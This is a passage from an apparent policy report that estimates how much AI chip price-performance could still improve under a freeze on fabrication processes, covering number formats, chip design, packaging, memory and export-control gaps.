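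A much larger jump came between the P100 of 2016 and the V100 of 2017. Nvidia moved from a 16 nm process to a customised 12 nm one, but transistor density rose by only 3% and clock speed by about as much. The V100 drew the same 300 watts as the P100 but was about six times as fast at 16-bit matrix arithmetic, or 4.4 times as fast per square millimetre. Nearly all of this gain came from tensor cores, which Nvidia said added only modestly to area and power. The V100 is probably the best evidence that a single design idea can improve performance more than several generations of manufacturing, but Nvidia could introduce tensor cores only once, so the jump is poor evidence for a steady rate of improvement.

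Intel's gains on a single process were less dramatic. Its first 14 nm processors came out in 2014, and it was still launching new 14 nm desktop chips in 2021 because its next process was delayed. Between 2015 and 2020, its best mainstream desktop processor went from four cores to ten and from a top speed of 4.2 GHz to 5.3 GHz, while the list price rose from about $350 to $488. Cores times clock speed per dollar therefore rose by roughly 18% a year. Part of the gain came from competition with AMD, which gave Intel a reason to sell more silicon for the money. Intel also helped raise clock speeds by revising the process several times without giving it a new number, so a ceiling defined only as "14 nm" would have allowed these revisions along with the rest of the gain.

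### From Hopper to Blackwell

The most relevant and most recent case is Nvidia's move from Hopper, the H100's generation, to Blackwell. TSMC makes both on variants of its 4 nm process. Epoch AI puts the GB200, an early Blackwell chip, at 1.76 times the H100's performance per dollar, and the later GB300 at 2.33 times.

The speeds and prices behind these figures allow a rough division of the gain. Each Blackwell chip contains two dies of about the largest size that a lithography machine can print, while the H100 has one of nearly that size. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and each Blackwell chip about 5,000 trillion, or 1.26 times as many per die. The GB200 is twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8, which counts as no gain under Epoch AI's measure. The GB300 is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, which adds a factor of 1.5 under the same measure.

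| Compared with the H100 | GB200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Two dies instead of one | × 2.0 | × 2.0 |
| Better use of each die, at 8 bits | × 1.26 | × 1.26 |
| Extra speed at 4 bits | × 1.0 | × 1.5 |
| Higher price per chip | ÷ 1.44 | ÷ 1.63 |
| Performance per dollar | 1.76 | 2.33 |

A second die adds to manufacturing costs, but buyers benefited because Nvidia charged much less than twice the price for twice the silicon. Per die, the GB200 costs 28% less than the H100 and the GB300 19% less, even though Blackwell has more high-bandwidth memory per die. For the GB200, this discount contributed more to the improvement than better use of each die did. Nvidia could afford the discount because its profit margins are high, but it can't keep cutting them indefinitely. For the GB300, 4-bit arithmetic is the largest source of improvement, accounting for almost half the gain.

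For most of Epoch AI's period from 2023 to 2025, Nvidia's buyers therefore faced something close to a real freeze in fabrication process. On the price-performance scale where an H100 at its 2025 price is 1, an H100 bought in early 2023 was at 0.80 and a GB300 bought in late 2025 was at 2.33. That is an increase of about 48% a year, almost exactly the overall trend, but measured at 8 bits the increase is only about 27% a year. Both rates include gains from price cuts and inflation.

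The H100 moved from the A100's 7 nm process to a 5 nm-class one, but in early 2023 it offered only 27% more performance per dollar. It was more than three times as fast and cost about 2.5 times as much. Prices reflect what buyers will pay as well as what chips cost to make, so one generation's price-performance is weak evidence of how much its process contributed.

### Is Hopper still competitive?

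Some analysts think Blackwell's advantage per dollar is smaller than Epoch AI's figures suggest. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, compared the B300, another late Blackwell chip, with the H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory. It estimated that the H200 offers about 70% of the B300's price-performance for training with 8-bit numbers. Building an equally powerful training cluster from H200s would cost around 50% more than building it from B300s.

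This mostly agrees with the table, since IFP's 70% implies that the B300 has a 1.4x advantage at 8 bits, close to the GB300's 1.5x. The disagreement is about whether to count the 4-bit speed. Industry experts whom IFP consulted said that, as of December 2025, AI companies weren't yet using it to speed up training. If the companies learned to, an H200 cluster would offer only 20% of the B300 cluster's price-performance.

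For inference, IFP found the two generations close to equal in many cases, because memory bandwidth is usually the bottleneck and a dollar buys about the same amount of it on either chip. Nvidia had advertised a 30-fold advantage for the GB200. IFP divided this by 2 for 4-bit arithmetic, by 3.5 for networking that Hopper chips could in principle also use, and by 2.5 for price, which leaves a factor of 1.7. The price adjustment looks too large, because in IFP's data a B200 server rents for only 1.57 times as much as an H200 server. Using that figure would leave a factor of about 2.7.

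The networking adjustment also favors Hopper. Nvidia no longer appears to sell the equipment that connected up to 256 Hopper chips. IFP's experts expected Blackwell to be 2.5 to 5 times as cost-effective as Hopper without that equipment when serving typical large models to users at commercial speeds. Li's index implies an even larger advantage for agentic work. Most of the advantage comes from connecting chips and supplying them with data, neither of which requires smaller transistors on the logic die.

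## How far could better chip design go on a fixed process?

With the fabrication process frozen, designers and programmers could probably still get two to three times as much training work out of each dollar of manufacturing cost. Most of the remaining gains can happen only once, and a good part of them would come from better software. Shorter number formats, the largest item in Dally's breakdown of Nvidia's past progress, are the clearest example of a source of gains that is running out.

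### Shorter numbers

A multiplier's area and energy use both grow with the square of the number of bits in its inputs. Multiplying two n-bit numbers produces n² one-bit products, which the circuit adds up into a 2n-bit result. Each adder takes in three bits and puts out two, so reducing n² bits to 2n takes roughly n² adders, as *Pareto-Optimal Quantized ResNet Is Mostly 4-bit* (2021) explains. Halving the number of bits therefore cuts the multiplier's area to about a quarter.

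The multiplier is only part of the circuit, though. The chip also has to add each product to a running total, which it keeps in a longer format so that rounding errors don't build up. According to figures in *Multiplication-Free Transformer Training via Piecewise Affine Operations* (2023), going from 32 bits to 16 cuts a multiplier's energy by 70% and its area by 79%. With a 32-bit adder included, the savings fall to 57% and 51%. Even a multiplier that took up no space would then save only 28% of the remaining area.

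AI chip designs run into the same limit. In *MX-Like Tensor Core for LLM Inference with NPU Integration* (2026), the circuit for the running total takes up 39–66% of the arithmetic area, and the 4-bit version uses 41% less power than the 8-bit one but only 14% less area. *INT v.s. FP* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a better result from a model of a matrix unit, where 4-bit numbers cut both energy and area by about 45%, which is still only a factor of 1.8.

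Very short numbers also need extra information. A 4-bit number in Nvidia's format can have only eight sizes, from 0 to 6, so each block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor. This raises storage to 4.5 bits per number. With the same scale factors, 2-bit numbers would take 2.5 bits each, so the next halving would save 44% instead of 50%. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) estimates that Nvidia's type of scale factor also adds 12.6% to the area of a tensor core, compared with a simpler type that allows only powers of two.

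Designers could still make 4-bit circuits smaller and more energy-efficient. Chen and colleagues estimate that circuits for 4-bit integers need 38% less energy and 30% less area than circuits for Nvidia's 4-bit floating-point numbers. In their inference tests, the integers were also more accurate on all 12 models if the software first mixed the values together to spread out unusually large ones. Huawei has more to gain, because none of its Ascend chips had built-in circuits for the new 4-bit training formats when *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) came out in April.

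### Can developers train in 4 bits?

Cheaper circuits help only if models can still learn with such coarse numbers. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small language models at different precisions and found that using fewer bits has much the same effect as making the model smaller:

effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

Here N is the number of parameters (the values a model learns), P is the number of bits and γ is a fitted constant. If the cost of training is proportional to the number of bits, 7 or 8 bits is best at any budget. Below 4 bits, a model would have to be more than four times as large to make up for the rounding, which would cancel the savings.

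Nvidia has since shown that 4-bit training can work at scale. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that trained on 10 trillion tokens. Its loss, a measure of prediction error, was within 1% of an 8-bit run's for most of training and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end. It scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for the 8-bit model, but did somewhat worse at coding. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model that trained on 20 trillion tokens, with a loss less than 0.4% above that of 16-bit comparison runs.

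Nvidia kept roughly 15% of these models' layers in a format longer than 4 bits, and that seems to be necessary. When Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues used 4 bits in every layer of an 8-billion-parameter model (*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, 2026), its training broke down after about 300 billion tokens. They also found that the ranking of methods didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so short tests can be misleading.

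It is less clear that 4 bits are worth using in the largest runs. Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, argue that rounding leaves some error that no amount of extra training removes:

loss = (a term that shrinks with model size and data) + ε_forward + ε_backward + E

The two ε terms are the lasting errors from rounding when the model makes a prediction and when it learns from the result. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal model. As training runs grow, the first term shrinks and the ε terms matter more. If 4-bit arithmetic is three times as fast as 16-bit, and 8-bit is 1.8 times as fast, the formula predicts that runs above about 5 × 10²² FLOP do better with 8 bits.

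Nemotron 3 Ultra took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per token for each parameter in use. This is over 100 times the predicted threshold, but Nvidia compared the run with 16-bit training, not with an 8-bit run of the same cost, so its success doesn't refute the prediction. The prediction is a long extrapolation, because Kim and colleagues' largest models had under a billion parameters. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026) also raises a theoretical objection. It analyses a simple learning problem with random rounding and concludes that low precision need not leave a permanent error if developers make the model wider as they train it longer. However, extra computing would then bring slower improvement.

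Measured speed gains are much smaller than the peak figures. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can do four to six times as many 4-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, but in *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), 4-bit arithmetic made training only about 20% faster. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, Hu (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter models and got a 47% speed-up with Nvidia's standard software. With custom software, the speed doubled.

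Some of that speed came with lower model quality. One of Hu's custom versions processed twice as many tokens per second as 16-bit training but ended with a 2.1% higher loss. Loss falls very slowly as training grows, so closing even a small gap takes much more data. The Chinchilla scaling law, a standard formula that relates loss to model size and data, implies that a model like Hu's would need about 80% more data to make up the difference. A more careful version was 44% faster with a 0.9% higher loss, which would take about a quarter more data to recover. In both cases the net gain is only 10–15%. This is a rough calculation, and developers can do better by switching to 16 bits for the last part of training, as the Dory team did.

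### Below 4 bits

Evidence for training with even shorter numbers is weak. *TernaryLM* (2026) tested a small model whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. Its perplexity (an error measure, where lower is better) was 58 on unseen text, compared with 28 for a 32-bit model with the same design and data. ParetoQ, a larger study summarised in *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026), covered precisions from 1 to 4 bits and models of up to 8 billion parameters. The best approach was to train at full precision for about 90% of the training budget, then switch to low precision. A chip with very fast 2-bit arithmetic would therefore speed up only the last tenth of training.

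Storing weights in very few bits is more useful for inference, where memory is often the bottleneck. For a fixed amount of memory, *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) favours more parameters over more bits per parameter. But Kumar and colleagues found that rounding a finished model's weights does more damage the more data the model has trained on, and developers now train on far more data per parameter than they used to.

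### Skipping zeros

If a share z of a model's multiplications involve a zero, skipping them can speed up the arithmetic by a factor of at most 1 ÷ (1 − z), so a model that is half zeros could run twice as fast. Nvidia's chips already offer this doubling, but only for zeros in a regular pattern. With irregular zeros, the chip has to find the nonzero values and route them to free multipliers, which takes extra circuitry and leaves some multipliers idle.

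Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey (2026), in *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs*, found that zeros made up as much as 51.5% of the weights in 29 models whose weights are restricted to −1, 0 and 1. They used the zeros to store the weights more compactly, which sped up a basic inference step by at most 1.28 times. The method doesn't help training.

Developers have had more success skipping whole sections of a model. Each expert layer of Nemotron 3 Ultra contains 512 small networks, called experts, and a token passes through only 22 of them. The model therefore uses 55 billion of its 550 billion parameters for any one token, in both training and inference. This works on ordinary chips and counts as algorithmic progress, so including it among hardware gains would count it twice. It probably also leaves fewer wasted multiplications for sparse hardware to remove.

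### Specialised chips

Nearly all AI chips already have matrix units, which have little waste left. By Dally's figures, instructions account for about 21% of the energy of a tensor-core operation, so a chip with no instructions could do at most 1.27 times as much arithmetic with the same energy. Chips waste more by moving data and waiting for it.

*Defying Moore* estimates how much a chip design could gain by reducing this waste. Its simulated 12 nm chip, Galileo, has about the same peak 16-bit speed as Nvidia's 7 nm A100 on a die 40% smaller. Galileo drops parts of a GPU that AI doesn't use and sends data to each processing unit before the unit requests it. Across a set of standard tests, it was 2.2 times as fast as the A100 in training and 2.5 times as fast in inference. Because the two chips have nearly equal peak speeds, almost all of this gain comes from keeping the arithmetic units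 busy.

In simulation, a larger version of Galileo was only 1.1 times as fast as the H100 in training and 1.4 times as fast in inference. It was slower at training BERT, a language model and the tested model closest to today's AI, because Nvidia's result used 8-bit arithmetic, which Galileo could also adopt. But nobody has built the chip, and new designs often struggle because their software is immature, so a real Galileo would probably do worse than the simulation.

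Dataflow chips go further in the same direction. Software plans where each piece of data will be at each moment, and results pass straight from one circuit to the next. Groq, an American start-up, built its first chip this way on a 14 nm process. The chip generated text very quickly, but it relied on about 230 megabytes of on-chip memory, so a 70-billion-parameter model needed hundreds of chips. Training would need even more memory to store intermediate results and the data for updating each weight, so this approach helps inference much more than training.

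Designers can also build a chip for one model architecture. Etched, another start-up, announced a 4 nm chip in 2024 that runs only transformers, the architecture behind most language models. The company projected that a server with eight of these chips would produce over 500,000 tokens per second when running inference on a 70-billion-parameter model, but this figure was not independently measured. The design also depends on models continuing to use the same architecture, and some already differ. Nemotron 3 Ultra, for example, combines the attention layers of a transformer with layers of a newer type called Mamba.

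The most extreme option is to build a model's weights into the circuitry, so the chip never has to fetch them from memory. The start-up Taalas did this with an 8-billion-parameter model on a 6 nm process, and in early 2026 it reported about 17,000 tokens per second for a single user. Such a chip can't train the model, because training changes the weights. This approach could therefore greatly weaken a cap on inference but would have almost no effect on a halt on training. Each new model would also need newly made chips.

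### Using existing chips better

In Hu's measurements, the 16-bit training run used ordinary software and reached about 44% of the chip's peak 16-bit speed, so perfect software could have made it at most 2.3 times as fast. Real software won't reach that limit, because some of the time goes to steps other than matrix multiplication. Large runs also lose time to communication between chips and to hardware failures.

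For 4-bit training, Hu's fastest software was 37% faster than Nvidia's on the same chip. Standard software typically computes a result in 16 bits, writes it to memory, reads it back, converts it to 4 bits and rearranges it for the next multiplication. Hu combined these steps so that the data stays on the chip. As with the other gains, programmers can do this only once for a given chip and type of model, but a new type of model has new inefficiencies they can remove.

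Gains like these would continue under all four kinds of freeze, even a production stop, unless governments also restricted software research. AI can help find them. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to improve programs, had made one important step in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster. Total training time fell by only 1%, because that step was a small part of training.

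### Using AI to design chips

Google also used AlphaEvolve to remove unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a planned processor, a small but real contribution to the chip's design.

Automated search can also choose a chip's overall layout, such as how many processing units and how much memory it has. In one set of simulations, the search method in *Mechanistic Critics for Sample-Efficient NPU Design-Space Exploration* (2026) found designs that cut the delay in generating text by a factor of 1.6 to 2.8 compared with the best design from a fixed grid. It needed about 60 simulations, while the grid used 1,440. However, the grid is a weak comparison, since standard optimisation methods beat it by a factor of 1.4 to 2.8 in a similar test of how fast a chip reads its input.

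These results are stronger evidence of faster design than of better final chips. *Defying Moore* puts the time from a chip's design code to a working chip at about 18 months. If AI shortened that, buyers would get the remaining improvements sooner, but the circuits for running totals would still take up the same area. On a fixed process, AI-assisted design would therefore mostly raise the residual rate in the first few years and lower it afterwards.

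### How much is left?

The table gives rough estimates of how much more training work a dollar of manufacturing cost could buy, compared with the leading chips of late 2026. The estimates are judgements based on the evidence above, and they exclude price cuts and improvements in memory and packaging.

| Source of gain | Low | Central | High | Would it survive a design freeze? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
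| Shorter or cheaper number formats | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 | Partly, on chips with 4-bit circuits |
| Sparsity | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 | Partly, on chips that can already skip zeros |
| Specialised circuits | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 | No |
| Better use of each chip | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | Yes |
| All four together | 1.2 | 2.6 | 9.2 | |

The high figure for number formats assumes Chen and colleagues' savings with no loss of quality. The high figure for specialised circuits is the area saving that *Defying Moore* attributes to better architecture. The high figure for better use assumes that Hu's 44% rises to 88%. The combined high figure is very unlikely, because all four improvements would have to go almost perfectly.

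If designers and programmers achieved the central gain of 2.6 times over five years, training work per dollar would rise by 21% a year. If the same gain took ten years, the rise would be 10% a year. The five-year rate is within the 13–24% range that Nvidia achieved with Maxwell on an unchanged process. Price-performance is usually measured in peak FLOP/s per dollar, which doesn't reflect better use of a chip, so the first three rows matter more for that measure. Their central values multiply to 1.7, or 11% a year over five years.

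A design freeze would rule out gains from new specialised circuits and from number formats or sparsity features that need new hardware. Software would still provide a gain of about 1.5 times, or perhaps 1.7 times if developers also made more use of existing 4-bit circuits. Peak computing per dollar would improve only through lower prices or cheaper manufacturing. If governments let companies finish chips already in development, at least one more generation would probably reach the market.

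## How far could packaging and memory go?

Packaging and memory could keep improving even if leading-edge fabrication were frozen, but they would help more with running AI models than with training them. After five years, a dollar might buy about 1.2 times as much training work and 1.6 to 2.5 times as much memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory. Much of the planned progress in packaging comes from putting more silicon into each chip, which makes the chip faster but also more expensive.

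### Operations per byte

A program's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. *XQuant* (2025) compares this with the chip's ridge point:

ridge point = peak operations per second ÷ memory bandwidth

If a program's intensity is below the ridge point, memory limits its speed and some arithmetic units sit idle. The H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so its ridge point is about 295 operations per byte, as *Photonic Fabric Platform for AI Accelerators* (2025) calculates.

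Suppose an H100 runs a model with 8 billion parameters. Generating one token takes about two operations per parameter, or 16 billion operations, which the chip could finish in 0.016 milliseconds. But it also has to read every parameter from memory. At 16 bits each, the parameters take up 16 gigabytes, and reading them takes 4.8 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units would be idle 99.7% of the time.

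Serving many users at once helps because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. With 295 users, the arithmetic would take as long as reading the parameters. However, each user also needs a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far. In a model built like Meta's Llama 3 8B, the cache for 30,000 tokens takes about 4 gigabytes, so only about 16 such users fit in the H100's 80 gigabytes. To generate one token for each of them, the chip would spend 24 milliseconds reading memory and only about half a millisecond on arithmetic.

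Training is usually limited by arithmetic, because the chip processes many tokens together. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, compare it to the stage of inference in which a model reads its prompt, where the same is true. For Alibaba's Qwen3 model, *FengHuang* (2025) found that generating text moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as reading the prompt. Reinforcement learning falls between ordinary training and text generation, because the model has to generate text before it can learn from it.

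The imbalance has grown. From 2012 to 2022, the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold but their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold, according to Ma and Patterson. Reading from separate memory chips also takes about 100 times as much energy as reading from memory on the logic die, according to an estimate in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

### Several dies on one base

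In most AI chips, the logic dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon that usually contains only wiring, and connect to it through small solder joints called microbumps. According to Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips*, a memory module on an ordinary circuit board has 64 data wires, while an HBM4 stack has 2,048 and moves 40 times as much data.

The interposer also lets designers exceed the maximum size of a die, which is about 850 square millimetres. Epoch AI reports that TSMC plans to go from packages 5.5 times that size in 2026 to packages 14 times that size in 2028. The 2028 package could hold about 2.5 times as much silicon as the 2026 one, but the extra silicon costs money, and a failure during assembly wastes more of it.

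Using several small dies instead of one large one can save money, because a large die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects are scattered at random, then:

yield = e^(−defects per unit area × die area)

In an example from Epoch AI, a process that yields 70% working chips at 137 square millimetres would yield only 12% at 800. By the same formula, 400-square-millimetre dies would yield 35%, so a wafer would provide almost three times as much working silicon as it would with 800-square-millimetre dies. Huawei probably considered this when it went from two dies of about 665 square millimetres to two of about 400 for its latest AI chip.

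A company with a better process gains less from splitting a die. With a quarter as many defects, the same split would save 23% of the silicon. Logic dies make up only about a seventh of the large Western designers' component costs, so this would lower those costs by about 3%. Chipmakers can also switch off the faulty parts of a large die and sell the rest, which reduces the saving further.

Designers can also make different parts of a chip on different processes. The research firm SemiAnalysis notes that on-chip memory no longer gets denser with each new process. Moving it to a cheaper die made on an older process would leave more room for arithmetic on the advanced one. Nvidia's Rubin similarly puts the circuits that communicate with other chips on separate dies.

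### Stacking with direct copper bonds

A die normally exchanges data with its neighbours through its edges. If designers double its width and height, its area and arithmetic capacity quadruple, but its perimeter only doubles. Stacking memory directly on the logic avoids this mismatch, because the connections can cover the whole face of the die.

The newest method is hybrid bonding, which presses copper pads on two pieces of silicon together without solder. Solder microbumps spaced 40 microns apart allow 625 connections per square millimetre. Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* gives a spacing of 6 microns for TSMC's hybrid bonding, which allows about 28,000.

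Stacking can save a lot of energy. Ma and Patterson estimate that moving the processor into the base of an HBM stack would cut power by a factor of two to three at the same bandwidth. At their figure of 40 watts per HBM4 stack, a chip with eight stacks would save roughly 160 to 210 watts. More densely connected designs could raise bandwidth as well.

Engineers can also stack one layer of logic on another. Huawei reports that its first phone chip of this kind fits 54% more transistors in a given footprint, uses 41% less power and reaches a 13% higher clock speed. The power saving makes each operation cheaper to run, but the higher density doesn't make the chip cheaper to manufacture, because the second layer of transistors needs its own piece of silicon.

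Heat is a bigger problem for AI chips. A phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts, while an AI chip draws hundreds, and stacking two layers doubles the heat that has to escape through the same surface. Ma and Patterson suggest running the logic at a lower voltage and clock speed. Lowering the voltage by 20% would cut switching energy by 36%, but the chip would be slower, so buyers would need more silicon for the same work.

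Stacking can also waste a lot of silicon. The cheapest approach bonds two whole wafers together before cutting them into dies, so a bad die can ruin a good one. In Epoch AI's example of 800-square-millimetre dies, only 1–2% of two-die stacks would work. Testing the dies first and bonding only the good ones would produce eight times as many working stacks from the same silicon, but it requires slower machines that place dies one at a time.

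SK Hynix will keep using solder for the memory in Nvidia's Rubin and wait until HBM5 to adopt copper bonds, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling*. For smaller devices, a Taiwanese company plans to ship memory bonded directly to processors in 2027 (Downing, 2026, *Nanya-backed Piecemakers bets edge AI devices will diverge from reliance on HBM*).

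### Wafer-sized chips

The American company Cerebras makes a single chip from each wafer instead of cutting it into many dies. Its third-generation chip, made on a 5 nm process, covers about 46,000 square millimetres and has around 900,000 small processing cores. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, such a chip would have about 120 defects. Spare cores can take over from the damaged ones, so yield is much less of a problem than the chip's size suggests.

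Data travels between cores without leaving the silicon, which is fast and saves energy, but memory capacity is limited. The whole wafer has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory, while a single HBM4 stack can hold 64. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so the wafer could hold everything needed to train a model only if the model had fewer than 3 billion parameters. Ma and Patterson note that language models soon outgrew the on-chip memory and that Cerebras had to add external DRAM, the ordinary kind of computer memory.

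The wafer for a Cerebras chip costs as much as one cut into ordinary dies. Cerebras saves on interposers and HBM, so wafer-sized chips would be one way around a freeze that covered only those two.

### Optical links between packages

Within a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, each chip can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others over copper. It can send only 100 gigabytes per second to chips outside the rack. Copper can carry such fast signals only a short distance, so longer links use light.

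Huawei already connects 384 chips this way and plans to connect 8,192. Nvidia plans a 576-chip system for 2028 with copper inside each rack and optical links between racks. Larger groups let developers spread a model over more memory, but optical modules draw power, take up floor space and sometimes fail. SemiAnalysis reports that Nvidia and Broadcom are both working on co-packaged optics, which convert between electricity and light inside the chip package. This saves energy by shortening the electrical part of the path.

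Better links don't make arithmetic hardware cheaper, though they can keep more of it in use. Everything in an H100 server except the chips adds 38% to the chips' cost, so even if all of it were free, a dollar would buy at most 1.38 times as much computing.

### How much cheaper would each operation get?

For training, the savings are modest. If better links and larger packages halved the 38% overhead, compute per dollar would rise by 16%. Adding 3% for better yields brings the total gain to a factor of about 1.2, or 4% a year over five years. A factor of 1.4 seems possible if stacking also saves a lot of energy. These gains would come on top of those from better chip design, although both estimates may include some of the same improvement in how fully developers use each chip.

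Inference could gain more. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's B300 at 0.2 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth per dollar. Rubin reads 22 terabytes per second and, at Bernstein's estimate of about $70,000 including memory, provides 0.31 gigabytes per second per dollar, 57% more than the B300. Most of this gain came from faster memory. One more gain of that size within five years would multiply bandwidth per dollar by 1.6, and two would multiply it by 2.5.

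### Would a freeze cover the tools?

A freeze aimed at new logic processes would leave nearly all of these methods open.

| Method | Main equipment | Under a process ceiling | If fabs at 7 nm and newer closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several dies on one base | Older lithography, machines that attach dies | Open | Open, with older dies |
| Hybrid bonding | Wafer bonders, die bonders, polishers | Open | Open, with older dies |
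| Wafer-sized chips | A complete logic fab | Open | Open, on older processes |
| Optical links | Older lithography, lasers | Open | Open |

Cerebras made its first wafer-sized chip on a 16 nm process in 2019. The structures that guide light on silicon are hundreds of nanometres wide, so they don't need advanced lithography either.

American export controls have a similar gap. According to Epoch AI, they cover some of the machines that make the vertical connections through the silicon, but not the machines that bond, align and inspect stacked dies. Governments could close the gap fairly easily, since few companies make the best bonding machines. The Austrian company EV Group leads in bonding whole wafers, and the Dutch company Besi leads in bonding individual dies. The research restrictions in MIRI's draft would probably cover packaging too.

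### Can a 14 nm chip rival a 4 nm GPU?

In November 2025, Wei Shaojun, a vice-president of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, proposed stacking 14 nm logic on 18 nm memory with hybrid bonding. Wei said this could approach the performance of Nvidia's 4 nm GPUs without foreign suppliers. TrendForce's *China Claims New Architecture Using 14nm Logic and 18nm DRAM* (2025) lists claimed figures of 120 trillion operations per second and 2 trillion per watt, which implies a power draw of 60 watts. Wei didn't specify the number format, and 3DTested called the design strictly hypothetical.

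The claim fails on speed, because it would take eight such chips to match one H100 at 16 bits. The efficiency figure is more ambitious, because the H100 performs only 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second per watt. Nvidia's V100, made on a comparable 12 nm process, performs 0.42 trillion, nearly five times less than Wei's figure. Shorter data paths and better circuits could close some of that gap, but Wei's figure may well refer to numbers with fewer than 16 bits. According to Geopolitechs, Wei also envisaged a supercomputer that would perform 10²¹ operations per second. At the stated speed and efficiency, it would need 8 million chips and 500 megawatts before cooling.

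Wei's start-up, Dongfang Suanxin, unveiled an actual 14 nm chip, the DF1000, in July 2026. The table compares the company's specifications for it, as reported in *Nvidia's future challenger?* (Chen, 2026), with those of two Nvidia chips.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | Memory bandwidth | Ridge point |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF1000 (14 nm) | 520 trillion | 6.4 TB/s | 81 |
| H100 (4 nm) | 989 trillion | 3.35 TB/s | 295 |
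| B300 (4 nm) | about 2,500 trillion | 8 TB/s | about 310 |

If these figures are right, the DF1000 could generate text up to 1.9 times as fast as an H100 when bandwidth is the limit. In training, it would be about half as fast as an H100 and a fifth as fast as a B300. So Wei's claim is right for bandwidth, at least against older 4 nm chips, but not for arithmetic.

Heat is harder to judge because Chen's report gives no power figure. The DF1000 would draw 260 watts at Wei's 2 trillion operations per watt, and 1,250 watts at the V100's efficiency. According to 快科技's *全球首款！国产3D AI芯片发布* (2026), the company offers an air-cooled server with eight of the chips. Cooling them with air would be difficult if each drew 1,250 watts.

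Cost is just as uncertain. The DF1000 would need as much silicon as four V100s if it had the V100's speed per square millimetre, but only about one full-sized die if its design were as compact as that of Galileo, the simulated 12 nm chip. The company bonds whole wafers, so it can't discard bad dies before bonding. Wei has acknowledged that stacking often lowers yields and that limited access to advanced processes still sets the upper limit on performance (TrendForce, *China's Dongfang Suanxin Unveils HBM-Free 14nm AI Chip*, 2026).

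It isn't clear how many DF1000s exist. At the launch, the company said shipments would begin by the end of 2026. A few days later, staff at its trade-fair stand said volume deliveries had already started, according to 东方财富网's *东方算芯展出DF1000* (2026). The company planned to launch a successor in the last quarter of the year, with twice the performance.

### Why memory is still expensive

DRAM stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The capacitor has to hold enough charge for the chip to read reliably, so engineers can't shrink it as easily as a transistor. They have had to make it taller and narrower instead, which makes it difficult to manufacture. Patel, Koch and Tanj (2024) write in *The Memory Wall* that DRAM density once grew about 100-fold per decade (58% a year) but only doubled in the latest decade (7% a year).

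Ma and Patterson found that the price of HBM rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, because taller stacks of denser dies are harder to make and package. The price of DDR4, a common type of ordinary DRAM, fell by 46% per gigabyte between 2022 and 2025. Some of that fall probably reflects a temporary glut, and all memory prices surged in the 2026 shortage, but Ma and Patterson expect the two trends to keep diverging.

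Buyers of AI chips still got more bandwidth per dollar, partly because Nvidia's high margins can absorb rising memory costs for a while.

Stacked flash memory could provide cheaper capacity. Ma and Patterson estimate that one stack could hold 512 gigabytes, about ten times as much as an HBM stack, and read data just as fast while drawing up to 80 watts. *When Is High-Bandwidth Flash Cost-Effective for LLM Inference?* (2026) assumes a limit of 20 watts per stack, which cuts the sustained speed to a sixth of their estimate. Flash also wears out with frequent rewriting, so it suits the fixed weights of a finished model but not training.

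### Freezing memory as well as logic

If a freeze covered only logic, memory makers could continue to shrink DRAM, build taller stacks and add wires. Memory accounts for 63% of spending on AI chip components, so if it became 10% cheaper each year and nothing else changed, a chip's components would cost 26% less after five years. Even a 10% annual decline may be optimistic, given how HBM prices have moved.

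Capping memory processes as well would therefore slow progress only slightly. Even rolling them back would do less damage than rolling back logic processes, because returning to the DRAM of ten years ago would only about halve the bits per wafer.

A limit on HBM production would have a much stronger effect, especially on inference. Training would suffer less, because designers can switch to ordinary DRAM. Huawei sells its Ascend 950 in two versions with the same logic dies. One has HBM-class memory and reads 4 terabytes per second, while the other probably uses a type of DRAM common in phones and reads 1.6 terabytes per second. Epoch AI estimates that the slower version makes up half of Huawei's AI chip production in 2026, mainly because China can't make enough HBM.

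The DF1000 avoids HBM in a different way, by bonding ordinary DRAM directly to the logic. A limit on HBM alone would cover neither chip. Governments could limit all DRAM instead, but then phones and computers would also run short of memory.

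## What would compute cost if only older processes were allowed?

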